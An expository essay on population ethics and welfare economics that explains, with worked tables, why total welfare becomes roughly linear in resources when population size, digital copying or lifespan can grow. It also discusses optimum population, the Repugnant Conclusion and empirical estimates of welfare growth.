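# How Population Growth, Copying and Life Extension Make Total Welfare Nearly Linear in Resources

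## Individual welfare, total welfare and the advantage of needing little

Welfare, or well-being, is how well things go for someone from their own point of view. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Welfare economics provides most of the formulas that relate welfare to resources.

Economists usually assume that a person's welfare is concave in resources, meaning that it rises with resources but by less for each further unit. The total welfare of a fixed group of people flattens out in the same way as the group grows richer. But if resources are also used to support more people, more copies of a mind that runs on a computer, or more years of life, total welfare may rise almost in proportion to resources.

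### The logarithmic function

The most common formula for concave welfare is

u(c) = ln(c/c0)

where c is the amount of resources one person has and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c0 is the neutral level: the resources at which a life, or a year of life, is worth exactly zero to the one who lives it. At c = c0 the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Below the neutral level welfare is negative. Since ln(2c/c0) = ln(c/c0) + ln 2, each doubling of resources adds the same amount, about 0.69, whether the person starts out poor or rich. The slope of the curve is 1/c, so an extra dollar is worth a thousand times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $1 million.

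Surveys fit this shape fairly well over the incomes people actually have. *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) drew on 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults of how they felt during daily life. Both their feelings and their overall life satisfaction rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The slope was as steep for high earners as for low earners, with no plateau above $75,000 a year, where some influential earlier work had found one. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* describes another study, in which Matthew Killingsworth compared a large American sample with two groups of ultra-wealthy people and found happiness still rising. These findings are correlations based on self-reported scores, and they support the logarithm as a measure of welfare only if one point on the reporting scale represents the same amount of welfare everywhere.

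Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, used data on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death to estimate that lifetime welfare in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. A logarithmic or similar function that stays the same over the whole period gives roughly a doubling. Their estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. With a rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method gives a fall of more than half. The logarithmic formula also assigns minus infinity to a person with nothing. Being dead or never born is not infinitely bad, so the usual repair is to give nonexistence a value of zero and apply the logarithm only to resource levels on which someone could survive.

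The neutral level, the consumption at which a life is worth exactly nothing, is harder to estimate than the shape of the curve. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) uses a yearly welfare function of 4.87 + ln c, where c is consumption in units of $38,000, the American figure per person in 2006. The paper sets the constant at 4.87 to match the value that the US Environmental Protection Agency places on preventing a death. Written as ln(c/c0), the function has a neutral level of about $292 a year, which is 38,000 × e^(−4.87). This figure is extrapolated from much higher American incomes, not based on observations of people living on $292 a year, and it is very sensitive to the inputs. The paper also tests its results with the value of life at half and at one and a half times the baseline. By the same arithmetic, the neutral level would then be about $3,300 and about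 $26.

In a simple example, a fixed group of ten people shares an endowment equally, and resources are measured so that the neutral level is 1.

| Endowment | Resources per person | Welfare per person | Total welfare | Gain per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 2 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 8 | 2.08 | 20.8 | 0.17 |
| 160 | 16 | 2.77 | 27.7 | 0.09 |
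| 320 | 32 | 3.47 | 34.7 | 0.04 |

The last 160 units buy as much welfare as the first 10 units above the neutral level did.

### What diminishing returns seem to give humans

Some writers on the long-run future expect endowments far larger than any in the table. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* that the people who decide how society goes may become millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Humans might then share the world with other beings that have claims of their own, including digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences. Concave welfare seems to help humans in this situation in two ways.

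A tiny share of a vast endowment gives humans most of what they could gain from all of it. Suppose the ten people start at the neutral level and the endowment is a trillion units. If they receive everything, each has a welfare of 25.3. If they receive a thousandth, each has 18.4, or 73 per cent as much. On the logarithmic function, every tenfold cut in their share lowers each person's welfare by 2.3 units, however large the endowment, so the proportion of welfare lost shrinks as the endowment grows. But a thousandth of an endowment of only 10,000 units would leave the ten where they started, at the neutral level.

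The logarithm is also a fairly weak case of concavity, because it has no ceiling. Suppose welfare were instead 1 − c0/c, which is also zero at the neutral level but never exceeds 1. A thousandth of the trillion units would then give the ten people all but about a hundred-millionth of the possible gain. How little humans need therefore depends heavily on whether their welfare levels off or keeps rising slowly, and surveys of people alive today cannot show which would happen with fortunes a billion times larger.

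The other advantage is priority, because the first units given to a poor person do more good than they would for a rich one. In the table's units, one more unit raises the welfare of someone who has 2 by 0.41, and of someone who has 32 by 0.03. If humans were poor beside much richer beings with the same welfare function, giving the next unit to a human would do the most good.

The two advantages require different comparisons. The claim that humans get most of what they could gain only requires comparing a human life with other possible versions of the same life, whereas the claim that a unit of resources does more good for a human than for someone else requires comparing the welfare of different beings.

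Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, base a compromise on how few resources humans need to be satisfied, with a division that leaves humans only 0.01 per cent of resources. Forethought likewise argues that, on easily satisfied views, a small fraction of all resources could achieve a near-best future.

### When the group can grow

The arithmetic so far keeps the number of beneficiaries fixed. If creating a person requires no resources beyond that person's share, the 320 units in the last row of the table could instead support a hundred people at 3.2 units each. Each would have a welfare of 1.16, about a third of what each of the ten had, but the total would be 116 instead of 34.7. If the endowment then doubled to 640, the total for ten people would rise only from 34.7 to 41.6. With two hundred people at 3.2 units each, the total would double from 116, because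 there would be twice as many people, each with the same welfare as before.

Resources might support more people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly, given the hardware, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Resources might also give people more time, through longer lives or through hardware that runs a mind faster and so fits more experienced years into one calendar year. Forethought observes that even a wholly self-interested person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Such a person's desire for more resources would not diminish in the usual way.

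This weakens both human advantages. A thousandth of the endowment may still give a fixed group of humans most of the welfare that group could gain, but this is no longer most of the welfare the whole endowment could have produced. Nor does it satisfy humans who want more descendants, copies or years of life. The priority of the poor changes too, because the alternative to helping a poor human may now be supporting a new person rather than helping someone rich. Giving two units to a person who already has 32 adds 0.06 to welfare, while the same two units could support a new person at twice the neutral level, with a welfare of 0.69.

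### Moments, lifetimes and populations

In this area, it is easy to confuse welfare at a moment, the welfare of a whole life and the welfare of a population. If the neutral level is 1 unit of resources a year, someone who has 4 units a year has a welfare of 1.39 in each year. If welfare adds up across years, eighty such years give a lifetime welfare of 111. Ten people with such lives have a total welfare of 1,109.

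In this example, returns diminish only within each year. Raising a year's consumption from 4 units to 8 adds 0.69 to that year's welfare, but it takes another 8 units to add the next 0.69. Ten more years at 4 units add 13.9 to lifetime welfare, as much as the first ten did. A person's lifetime welfare may therefore grow steadily with resources even when their yearly welfare is sharply concave, if the resources are used to add years of life.

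Economists and philosophers tend to define total welfare differently. Adhami and colleagues multiply the number of people alive by welfare per person in one year, which gives a yearly flow comparable to GDP. Philosophers usually consider welfare over whole lives. In the survey *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) assigns each person a lifetime level of well-being and counts everyone who ever lives.

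The difference can change how we judge a society. Suppose a society always has ten members, each with a yearly welfare of 1.39. In one version, each member lives for eighty years. In the other, each lives for forty years and is then replaced. Both versions have the same yearly flow of welfare and the same total over eighty years, but the second has twice as many lives, so the average life contains half as much welfare.

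*The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) defines a neutral life as one that, taken as a whole, is neither better nor worse for the person leading it than a life without any experiences. Because the definition applies to the whole life, a life can contain years below zero and still be well worth living.

### Five ways to rank populations

Higher total welfare is better only on some views of what makes one population better than another. In the formulas below, N is the number of people who ever live and Q is their average lifetime welfare.

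- On the total view, an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, N × Q.
- On the average view, an outcome is better the higher its welfare per person, Q.
- On a critical-level view, a new life adds value only by the amount its welfare exceeds a set positive level α, so the value of an outcome is N × (Q − α).
- On a variable-value view, further good lives add less value the more lives there already are; a common formula is Q × f(N), where f rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling.
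- On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist anyway, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain.

Bossert and colleagues distinguish the neutral level, which concerns what a life is worth to the person who lives it, from the critical level, which is part of a moral ranking of populations. Someone whose welfare is positive but below the critical level has a life worth living, but on a critical-level view that person's existence makes the outcome worse.

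The views disagree on the choice between ten people with 32 units each and a hundred with 3.2 each. If the welfare figures, 3.47 and 1.16 per person, are lifetime levels, the total view favours the hundred and the average view favours the ten. A critical level of 0.5 favours the hundred, by 66 to 30, while a critical level of 1 favours the ten, by 25 to 16. On a variable-value view, the answer depends on how quickly f levels off. If the ten already exist and the other ninety would be added at their expense, a person-affecting view favours not adding them, since each of the ten would lose two thirds of their welfare.

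### One scale for everybody

Every figure so far depends on the assumption that welfare can be measured on one scale for all the beings concerned. This is a strong assumption, and philosophers and economists dispute it. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, say that units of well-being are a simplification for illustration and do not imply that anyone can measure well-being precisely. According to Bossert and colleagues, the two fundamental difficulties in comparing populations are making meaningful comparisons of different individuals' welfare and determining what makes a life valuable at all.

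Part of the trouble is the technical problem of comparing utilities between people. In the standard construction, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an observer infers a person's utilities from that person's choices among gambles. Shulman and Bostrom explain that these choices don't fix the scale. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, but it gives the person ten times as much weight in a sum over the population. Adding utilities across people therefore requires a further rule that puts them on a common scale. Some proposed rules give every agent an equal say, but Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a psychologically complex mind. Using the same function ln(c/c0) for everyone is also a rule for setting a common scale, and it is much more plausible among humans than between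 humans and minds of a very different build.

The total view also needs a fixed zero. When group size is constant, the position of zero doesn't affect comparisons, because moving it changes every total by the same amount. When groups differ in size, it can change which group has the higher total. If the true neutral level were 2.7 times as high as supposed, everyone's welfare would be lower by 1, and the ten people would have more welfare than the hundred even on the total view, by 25 to 16, as they did with a critical level of 1. The neutral levels of $26 and $3,300 that follow from the range Adhami and colleagues test are almost 5 units of welfare apart.

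## Why a freely chosen population size makes the total linear

Suppose that everyone agrees on the neutral level and that whoever controls an endowment can also choose how many people live on it. Economists call choosing that number the problem of optimum population. In *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, Arrhenius and Campbell define the optimal size as the one that maximises value within the limits of available resources. On the total view, the maximum value is proportional to the endowment, even though each person's welfare is concave in their resources.

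### Deriving the result

If N people share an endowment R equally, each has R/N and their total welfare is

W = N × u(R/N)

Because welfare is concave, equal sharing gives the largest sum. Now write c for each person's share. The number of people is then R/c, and the formula becomes

W = R × u(c)/c

The endowment now appears only as a multiplier. The other factor, u(c)/c, is the welfare produced per unit of resources, and it depends only on how much each person has. So the task is to find the share that makes u(c)/c as large as possible. This is the best level, c*. Someone with twice the endowment would choose the same c* and support twice as many people. The best total is

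W* = k × R, where k = u(c*)/c*

The constant k is the welfare yield, the total welfare gained per unit of resources. The shape of u affects the size of k, but total welfare is linear in R as long as a best level exists.

At the best level the slope of u(c)/c is zero, which gives the condition

u(c*) = c* × u′(c*)

where u′(c) is the welfare someone gains from one more unit. The left side is what a newcomer adds to the total. The right side is what everyone else loses by giving up c* units to support that newcomer. If the left side is larger, another person raises the total, and if the right side is larger, there are already too many people. Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, uses this comparison as the classical utilitarian test of whether the planet is too full.

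For logarithmic welfare, u(c) = ln(c/c0) and u′(c) = 1/c, so the right side of the condition is always 1. The best level therefore satisfies ln(c*/c0) = 1, which means

c* = e × c0 ≈ 2.72 × c0

Everyone has a welfare of exactly 1, so the total equals the number of people, R/(e × c0), or about 0.37 × R/c0. Atkinson puts the neutral level at $1.25 a day, then the international line for extreme poverty, and gets a best level of $3.40 a day. World average consumption was more than seven times that.

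With an endowment of 100 and a neutral level of 1, the best population is about 37 people, and total welfare is about 37. If the endowment doubles, both figures double. The table compares this with a population that stays at 37.

| Endowment | Total for 37 people | Best number of people | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.8 | 37 | 36.8 |
| 200 | 62.4 | 74 | 73.6 |
| 1,000 | 122 | 368 | 368 |
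| 10,000 | 207 | 3,679 | 3,679 |

### The result without calculus

On a graph of welfare against resources per person, a straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has slope u(c)/c. The steepest such line is tangent to the curve at c*, and its slope is k. Welfare per unit of resources is lower to the left of c* because people use too much of their small shares just to reach the neutral level, and lower to the right because of diminishing returns.

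The same result can be shown even more simply, without a graph. Some society makes the best use of 100 units of resources. With 200 units, two copies of that society could exist side by side, so the best total at least doubles. If societies can also be halved, the best total can't more than double, because half of that 200-unit society would use 100 units and produce more welfare than the best 100-unit society, which is impossible.

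*Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) proves which rules for choosing a population size have this scaling property. It assumes that people share a single resource equally and treats population size as continuous. A rule is homogeneous if multiplying the resource by some number multiplies the chosen population by the same number. Given some technical conditions, the homogeneous rules are exactly those that maximise a sum of welfare, possibly after subtracting a critical level or giving extra weight to the worse off.

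The total remains linear in resources even when shares are unequal. Atkinson considers a case in which half the people have more than the average and half have less, and the pattern of inequality stays the same as the population changes. Suppose the richer half have 1.6 times the average and the poorer half 0.4 times. With logarithmic welfare, the average that maximizes total welfare rises to 3.4 times the neutral level, and 100 units of resources support about 29 people with a total welfare of about 29. This total is a fifth lower than with equal shares, but doubling the endowment still doubles it.

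### Other welfare functions

The logarithm is only one possible shape. In this table, m is the minimum a mind needs to exist, and the neutral level in the last row is 1.

| Welfare of one person | Best level | Best total |
|---|---|---|
| ln(c/c0) | 2.72 × c0 | 0.37 × R/c0 |
| 1 − c0/c | 2 × c0 | 0.25 × R/c0 |
| √c | none, less is always better | no limit |
| √c, with a minimum of m | m | R/√m |
| ln(1 + c) | none, less is always better | approaches R |
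| c − 1 | the whole endowment for one person | R − 1 |

If welfare is the square root of resources, no population size is best. A person with nothing has zero welfare, and the first small amount of resources raises welfare very steeply, so dividing the endowment among more people always raises the total. The total is √(R × N), which grows without limit as N grows. But any real mind needs some resources. If each needs at least 0.01 units, an endowment of 100 supports 10,000 minds with a welfare of 0.1 each and a total of 1,000, and doubling the endowment doubles this total. Welfare per unit of resources then depends only on the minimum a mind needs. If that minimum fell to a hundredth of its former level, welfare per unit would rise tenfold.

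With ln(1 + c), adding people also always increases total welfare, but the total has a ceiling proportional to the endowment. An endowment of 100 gives a total of 69 with a hundred people, 95 with a thousand and 99.5 with ten thousand. The total never reaches 100, however large the population.

With the welfare function c − 1, by contrast, the total is R − N, because each person needs one unit to reach the neutral level and has no diminishing returns after that. The total is therefore highest when one person has everything. It is 99 with an endowment of 100 and 199 with 200, so it is nearly linear in resources without any population growth.

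Renstrom and Spataro argue that classical utilitarian models tend to produce very large populations at the level where existence is a matter of indifference. They reason that, with concave utility and a fixed amount of resources, adding a person always raises the sum. This is true of √c and ln(1 + c), where welfare is zero when resources are zero. But with a function such as the logarithm, which reaches zero at a positive level of resources, adding a person no longer raises the sum once the share per person has fallen below c*.

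How far c* lies above the neutral level also depends on the function. Atkinson discusses a form used by the economist Partha Dasgupta which, rescaled to have a ceiling of 1, is 1 − (c0/c)^σ. The best level is then (1 + σ)^(1/σ) times the neutral level, which is twice the neutral level when σ is 1 and about 1.6 times when σ is 3. The faster welfare levels off, the less each person should have. But when σ is 3, people at the best level have three quarters of the maximum welfare, so a best level close to the neutral level in resources need not mean a poor life.

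Atkinson also shows that for any population, however small, some concave welfare function makes that population the best one. The function can be two straight pieces that meet at the chosen level, the first steeper than the line from the origin and the second flatter. So concavity alone doesn't determine whether the best use of an endowment is to have many poor people or a few rich ones.

### Why the total is only nearly linear

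Blackorby and colleagues point out that exact scaling is impossible because people come in whole numbers. With logarithmic welfare and an endowment of 4, one person would have a welfare of 1.39, and two people would have 0.69 each, for the same total. The formula gives 1.47, so the loss is about 6 per cent. At an endowment of 100, the loss is about 0.002 per cent.

Fixed resource requirements matter more. A society may need roads, courts or a power supply before anyone can live there. If these take 20 units whatever the population, the total is k × (R − 20). Doubling resources from 100 units to 200 then raises the total from 29.4 to 66.2, which is more than double, while doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies it by 2.002. Resources that each person needs, such as those used in childhood, don't affect linearity. They count as part of that person's share, so they raise c* and lower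 the yield.

These departures shrink in proportion as the endowment grows. For very large endowments they hardly matter.

### When the conditions fail

Other departures from linearity do not shrink. The derivation assumes that each added life requires the same amount of resources, that no scarce input limits the number of lives, that lives neither harm nor benefit one another, and that total value is the sum of the value of each life. The examples below again use logarithmic welfare and a neutral level of 1.

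The resources needed per life may rise as the population grows if people use the best land and materials first. Suppose that supporting N people at a given standard of living takes resources in proportion to N^1.25. Doubling the endowment then raises the highest achievable total welfare by only 74 per cent, whatever the initial endowment. If the resources needed per life instead fell as the population grew, for instance because of mass production, doubling the endowment would more than double the total.

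A scarce input that nobody can multiply limits the total more severely. Suppose there is room for only fifty people. With 100 units of resources, the limit has no effect, because the best population is 37. With 200 units, fifty people have a total welfare of 69, slightly below the 74 possible without the limit. With 400 units, the total is 104 instead of 147, and each further doubling of resources adds just 35. Once the room is full, the population is fixed, so additional resources bring diminishing returns again.

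Labour differs from other inputs because new people bring it with them. Córdoba and Liu (2022), in *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, study a planner who chooses consumption and numbers of children when land is fixed. Children cost goods and their parents' time, and they grow up to work. In the long run, the efficient population is proportional to the amount of land, and consumption per person does not depend on it, because twice the land with twice the workers gives twice the output. If family size were fixed, extra land would make people richer instead. The planner follows parents' concern for their own children and discounts later generations, which departs from the pure total view, but the paper shows that proportional scaling can hold in a much fuller model of an economy.

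Lives can also affect each other. Atkinson mentions that more people could put pressure on infrastructure and the climate but also produce new ideas. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, argues that people who discuss population often count the harms of growth and ignore its benefits. Suppose each person's welfare is ln(c) + b × ln(N), where b is negative if crowding dominates and positive if people benefit from company and invention. Doubling the endowment then multiplies the best total by 1.88 if b is −0.1 and by 2.16 if b is +0.1. These differences from linear growth are small over one doubling, but after thirty doublings the total would be about a seventh of the linear prediction in the first case and about ten times the prediction in the second. The sign of b is uncertain. Atkinson quotes a review that calls the evidence for faster technical progress in larger economies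 "inconsistent".

The linear result depends on a moral view that adds across lives. Blackorby and colleagues observe that, on the average view, the best population is one person, however much there is to share, so the value of the outcome is as concave in resources as that person's welfare. A critical-level view still adds across lives, so it keeps the total linear, with a higher c*. The total also stays linear if a concave function is applied to each person's welfare before adding, to favour the worse off. Atkinson notes that, surprisingly, this concern for equality can make the best population larger when everyone is identical.

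### The Repugnant Conclusion

If more people can make up for a lower quality of life, they can apparently do so without limit. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) states it by comparing population A, ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, with a far larger population Z, whose members all have lives barely worth living. A ranking of populations implies the Repugnant Conclusion if it puts Z above A whenever Z is large enough.

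The total view multiplies the number of lives by their average welfare, so enough lives with low welfare can outweigh fewer lives with high welfare. Ten billion lives with a welfare of 100 have a total welfare of a trillion, and any number of lives above ten trillion with a welfare of 0.1 has a higher total. Many philosophers consider this a serious objection to the total view. The linear result seems to face the same objection, because it also relies on replacing richer lives with more numerous ones.

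One defence of the total view appeals to limited resources. With logarithmic welfare and an endowment of 100, ten people have a total welfare of 23, while ninety-nine people, each barely above the neutral level, have a total of 1. On the total view, ten people are better than ninety-nine, and 37 are better than either. Someone who maximises total welfare from a given endowment would stop adding people when each had 2.72 times the neutral level, well before everyone's life was barely worth living.

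This is correct as arithmetic, but it depends on the welfare function. With √c or ln(1 + c) and no minimum cost, the best policy is to keep dividing the endowment until everyone has almost nothing. Even with the logarithm, people may disagree about how good a life at c* is. With Adhami and colleagues' baseline neutral level of $292 a year, c* would be about $790 a year and welfare there would be 1, compared with 4.87 for the average American in 2006. Some readers will find a world full of such lives nearly as repugnant as Z.

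The defence also treats people only as consumers. Atkinson describes the Sidgwick–Meade rule, under which an extra person reduces the resources left for others by what they consume minus what they add to production. Suppose each person produces p units, on top of a fixed endowment of 100. The best population changes as follows.

| Output per person, p | Best resources per person | Welfare of each | Best number of people |
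|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 0.77 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 0.39 | 173 |
| 1 | none, approaches 1 | approaches 0 | no limit |

As long as p, the amount each person produces, is below the neutral level of 1, the best total stays proportional to the endowment. If p equals the neutral level, each newcomer slightly raises the total and slightly lowers everyone's share, so the Repugnant Conclusion returns even though the endowment is limited. If p is slightly above the neutral level, the total grows without limit and lives settle just above that level. Córdoba and Liu find a similar dividing line in their model, where vanishing consumption and an infinite population are optimal only if the net cost of children is zero.

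Real production usually needs land and materials as well as labour, so p would eventually fall as the population grew. Atkinson adds that if machines come to do most conventional work, people will contribute less to production and the best population will be smaller. The resource-limit defence is strongest if that happens.

### What is feasible and what is better

A more basic objection is that the Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about which of two populations is better, whether or not anyone could bring them about, so it doesn't depend on a fixed endowment. Limits on resources can explain why a believer in the total view would not aim for Z, but they don't change that view's ranking of Z above A. Budolfson and Spears also distinguish policy from the ranking of outcomes. They think limits on what is feasible help make the policy recommendations of rival views agree. They answer the philosophical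 problem separately, arguing that no plausible ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so implying it should not count against a view.

Schmidt (2020), in *Resources and the acceptability of the Repugnant Conclusion*, accepts that feasibility cannot change which world is better and instead uses resources to explain the intuition. He argues that Z must have many more resources than A and that people overlook this when they compare the two worlds. He adds a world A− with A's resources and Z's huge population, and a world Z+ with Z's resources and A's small population. The figures below are illustrative and assume logarithmic welfare.

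| World | Endowment | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 4.61 | 46.1 |
| A− | 1,000 | 5,000 | −1.61 | −8,047 |
| Z | 5,050 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 49.8 |
| Z+ | 5,050 | 10 | 6.22 | 62.2 |
| Best use of Z's endowment | 5,050 | 1,858 | 1.00 | 1,858 |

Z has five times A's resources but only slightly more welfare, because it spreads them so badly. Schmidt argues that Z seems repugnant because nobody with its resources would use them that way. In his view, Z is repugnant compared with Z+, and people mistake this for Z being worse than A. He compares choosing Z over Z+ to saving one of a stranger's arms when one could have saved both with the same personal sacrifice. That would be a horrible choice, but if there were only enough medical supplies to save one arm, saving it would be better than doing nothing.

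This may explain part of the intuition, but I doubt it would move many opponents of the total view.

Resources matter in this argument only for the welfare they produce. Calling Z better because it has more resources therefore means calling it better because it has more total welfare, and whether more total welfare makes a world better is the point in dispute. Someone could take all five rows of the table into account and still prefer A to Z.

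Schmidt agrees that resources do not have diminishing value when the population can grow. He combines this with an intuition he calls More of Both, which says that as a world gains resources, it should have more people, or at least no fewer, and each of them should be better off. The total view does not support this under the derivation's conditions. If the endowment rises from 1,000 to 5,050, the best population rises from 368 to 1,858 and each person's welfare stays at 1, so the whole gain comes from adding people. Anyone who wants some of the gain to come from better lives has to reject one of the conditions, for example by supposing that larger populations make each life better, or else rank populations by something other than total welfare.

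## Adding people: optimum population and the measured weight of numbers

Human populations are the oldest example of resources turning into more lives, and the only one with data. Economists have long asked how many people there should be, and some have recently measured how much population growth has added to total welfare.

### The optimum population

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that if newcomers are happy on the whole, a utilitarian has to weigh the happiness they gain against the happiness everyone else loses. On this total view, population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. Sidgwick thought Malthusian economists often assumed that it should stop growing where average happiness was highest.

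The two stopping points can be far apart. Suppose an island can feed 100 people with 10 units each, 800 people with 3 units each, or 1,600 people with 1.5 units each. With logarithmic welfare and a neutral level of 1, average welfare is highest with 100 people. Total welfare is 230, 879 and 649 respectively, so the best population by Sidgwick's rule is 800.

The rule requires the average life to be worth living. As evidence that it is, Sidgwick noted that most people, in most conditions, act as if death were one of the worst evils. Economists now use a more precise version of this evidence, the extra pay people demand for taking small risks of death.

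The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, objects that Sidgwick asserts the rule without really arguing for it. Sidgwick does reason that the rule follows if the ultimate end is happiness on the whole and one person's happiness matters only as part of that whole. But this premise already contains the total view, so Quiggin's objection seems fair.

Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, treated the number of people as one unknown in a larger problem, along with their quality and the distribution of means and labour. Dasgupta's *On the concept of optimum population* (1969) took up the question in modern economic theory. Atkinson discusses one of Dasgupta's welfare functions, which levels off towards a ceiling. Under this function, the best level is never more than 2.72 times the neutral level. Dasgupta later became critical of the whole approach. His *Population, consumption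 and resources* (1997) argues that existing theories are broadly variants of the average and total views, and that both have deficiencies, largely because they rely on a defective concept of personhood.

In an economy where people produce as well as consume, there may be no optimum. Renström and Spataro show in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism* that, under standard assumptions, the fastest possible population growth is best on the total view and the slowest is best on the average view. This resembles the earlier case where no finite population is best because each newcomer produces at least as much as the neutral level.

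Whether the total view implies a limit on adding people therefore depends on how real constraints affect the people already there. Ord considers it very unclear whether the world's population has passed that limit, or even the lower level at which average welfare peaks.

### Measuring what population growth adds

Adhami and colleagues introduce their study with two hypothetical countries whose productivity grows along the same path. One keeps its population constant and becomes richer per person, while the other keeps consumption per person constant and gains people. Only the first country counts as a success in conventional growth statistics, though both had the same possibilities.

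Their alternative starts from total welfare in one year, W = N × u(c). A population increase of 1 per cent raises W by 1 per cent. If consumption per person rises by 1 per cent, W rises by c × u′(c)/u(c) per cent, which is usually less. Dividing by this fraction puts both effects into units of consumption growth:

welfare growth = v × population growth + growth in consumption per person

where v = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

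The value-of-life factor v is the value of one year of life divided by one year's consumption per person. "Welfare growth" is the rate at which consumption per person would have to rise, with a constant population, to add as much to total welfare as the actual changes in population and consumption do. It equals growth in consumption per person when v is 0 and growth in total consumption when v is 1.

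The paper measures v directly only for the United States in 2006. The Environmental Protection Agency valued preventing one death at $7.4 million. A middle-aged American had about 40 years left to live, so each year was worth $185,000, or 4.87 times consumption per person. With logarithmic welfare, v equals u, so the paper's yearly welfare function, 4.87 + ln c, also gives v for every other country and year. In 2019, v was nearly 5 in the United States and just under 2 in Ethiopia. The average since 1960 is 2.7.

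The $7.4 million is based on what people will accept for a small risk of losing the rest of their existing lives. To apply it to births, Adhami and colleagues assume that a year in a new life is worth as much as a year added to an existing one. They point out that an added year could be worth more than an average one, because of experiences and relationships that develop with age, or less, because of poorer health.

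Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, welfare grew by an average of 6.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.1 per cent for consumption per person. Population grew by 1.8 per cent a year and accounted for two thirds of welfare growth. If larger countries count for more, which gives China a large role, the share falls to about half.

Counting population growth changes the ranking of countries a great deal. Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and only threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30 per cent. Mexico's welfare grew by 8.6 per cent a year, which moves it from the 36th percentile for consumption growth to the 88th for welfare growth. Japan's welfare grew by 4.9 per cent a year, and it falls to the 32nd percentile. In the 2010s Japan's welfare growth was slightly negative, because a population decline of 0.15 per cent a year outweighed a rise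 of 0.4 per cent in consumption per person.

Total welfare itself grows at only 1/v times these rates. Its growth rate equals population growth plus 1/v times consumption growth. The last two columns below apply this formula to the paper's averages for each country, so they are approximate.

| Country | Growth in consumption per person | Population growth | Average v | Welfare growth in consumption units | Growth in total welfare | Total welfare growth ÷ total consumption growth |
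|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% | 2.6% | 0.67 |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.47 |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.36 |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.30 |

If total welfare had risen in proportion to total consumption, the last column would show 1. If Japan's population had not grown at all, its entry would be about 0.26. Real countries fall well between these extremes, and the larger the share of their consumption growth that came from population growth, the closer they are to 1.

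Population can grow because more people are born or because people live longer. *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) separates the two for 24 mostly rich countries. It simulates each population with death rates at every age fixed at their level in the first year of data (1960 for most countries), but with actual births and migration. This lowers population growth from 0.72 to 0.53 per cent a year, so nearly three quarters of the growth came from births and migration and the rest from longer lives. In Italy and Japan, longer lives explained about three quarters of the growth.

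The size of the population effect depends on v. Baseline welfare growth, averaged across countries weighted by population, is 5.9 per cent a year. It rises to 10.6 per cent if v is 4.87 everywhere and falls to 4.4 per cent if v is 1, though population still contributes 36 per cent of that lower growth. Allowing for inequality within countries makes little difference on average. A fuller model, which adds leisure and parents' concern for their children, lowers estimated annual welfare growth in the United States from 5.4 to 4.7 per cent for 2003–2019. In Mexico the estimate falls from 6.5 to 3.4 per cent for 2006–2019, mainly because leisure declined and parents had fewer children without investing much more time in each.

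Adhami and colleagues warn that they do not model production, so they cannot make policy recommendations. To judge whether birth rates are too low, one would also need to know how extra people affect pollution, ideas and the skills of others. They also do not argue that the total view is correct. They apply it only to people who were actually born or died in the period, so their calculation does not involve the enormous populations of the Repugnant Conclusion.

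### From the value-of-life factor to the best level

Consumption per person is at its best level when v = 1, which is the same as the condition for the best population, u(c) = c × u′(c). If v is above 1, consumption is above that level and sharing a fixed endowment among more people raises total welfare, while if v is below 1, sharing it further lowers the total. An average of 2.7 puts consumption in most of these countries well above the best level, if creating people took no resources beyond what they consume and they produced nothing.

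The paper doesn't calculate the best level of consumption per person, but its neutral level of about $292 a year implies a best level of about $793. At that level, the amount that one average American consumed in 2006 could support 48 people, with a total welfare of 48 instead of the one American's 4.87.

There are good reasons to distrust this result. The lowest national average in the sample, about $369 a year for Zimbabwe in 1995, is still above the neutral level. The estimate of the value of life comes from a country about a hundred times richer, and only the assumed shape of the welfare function connects that estimate to the neutral level.

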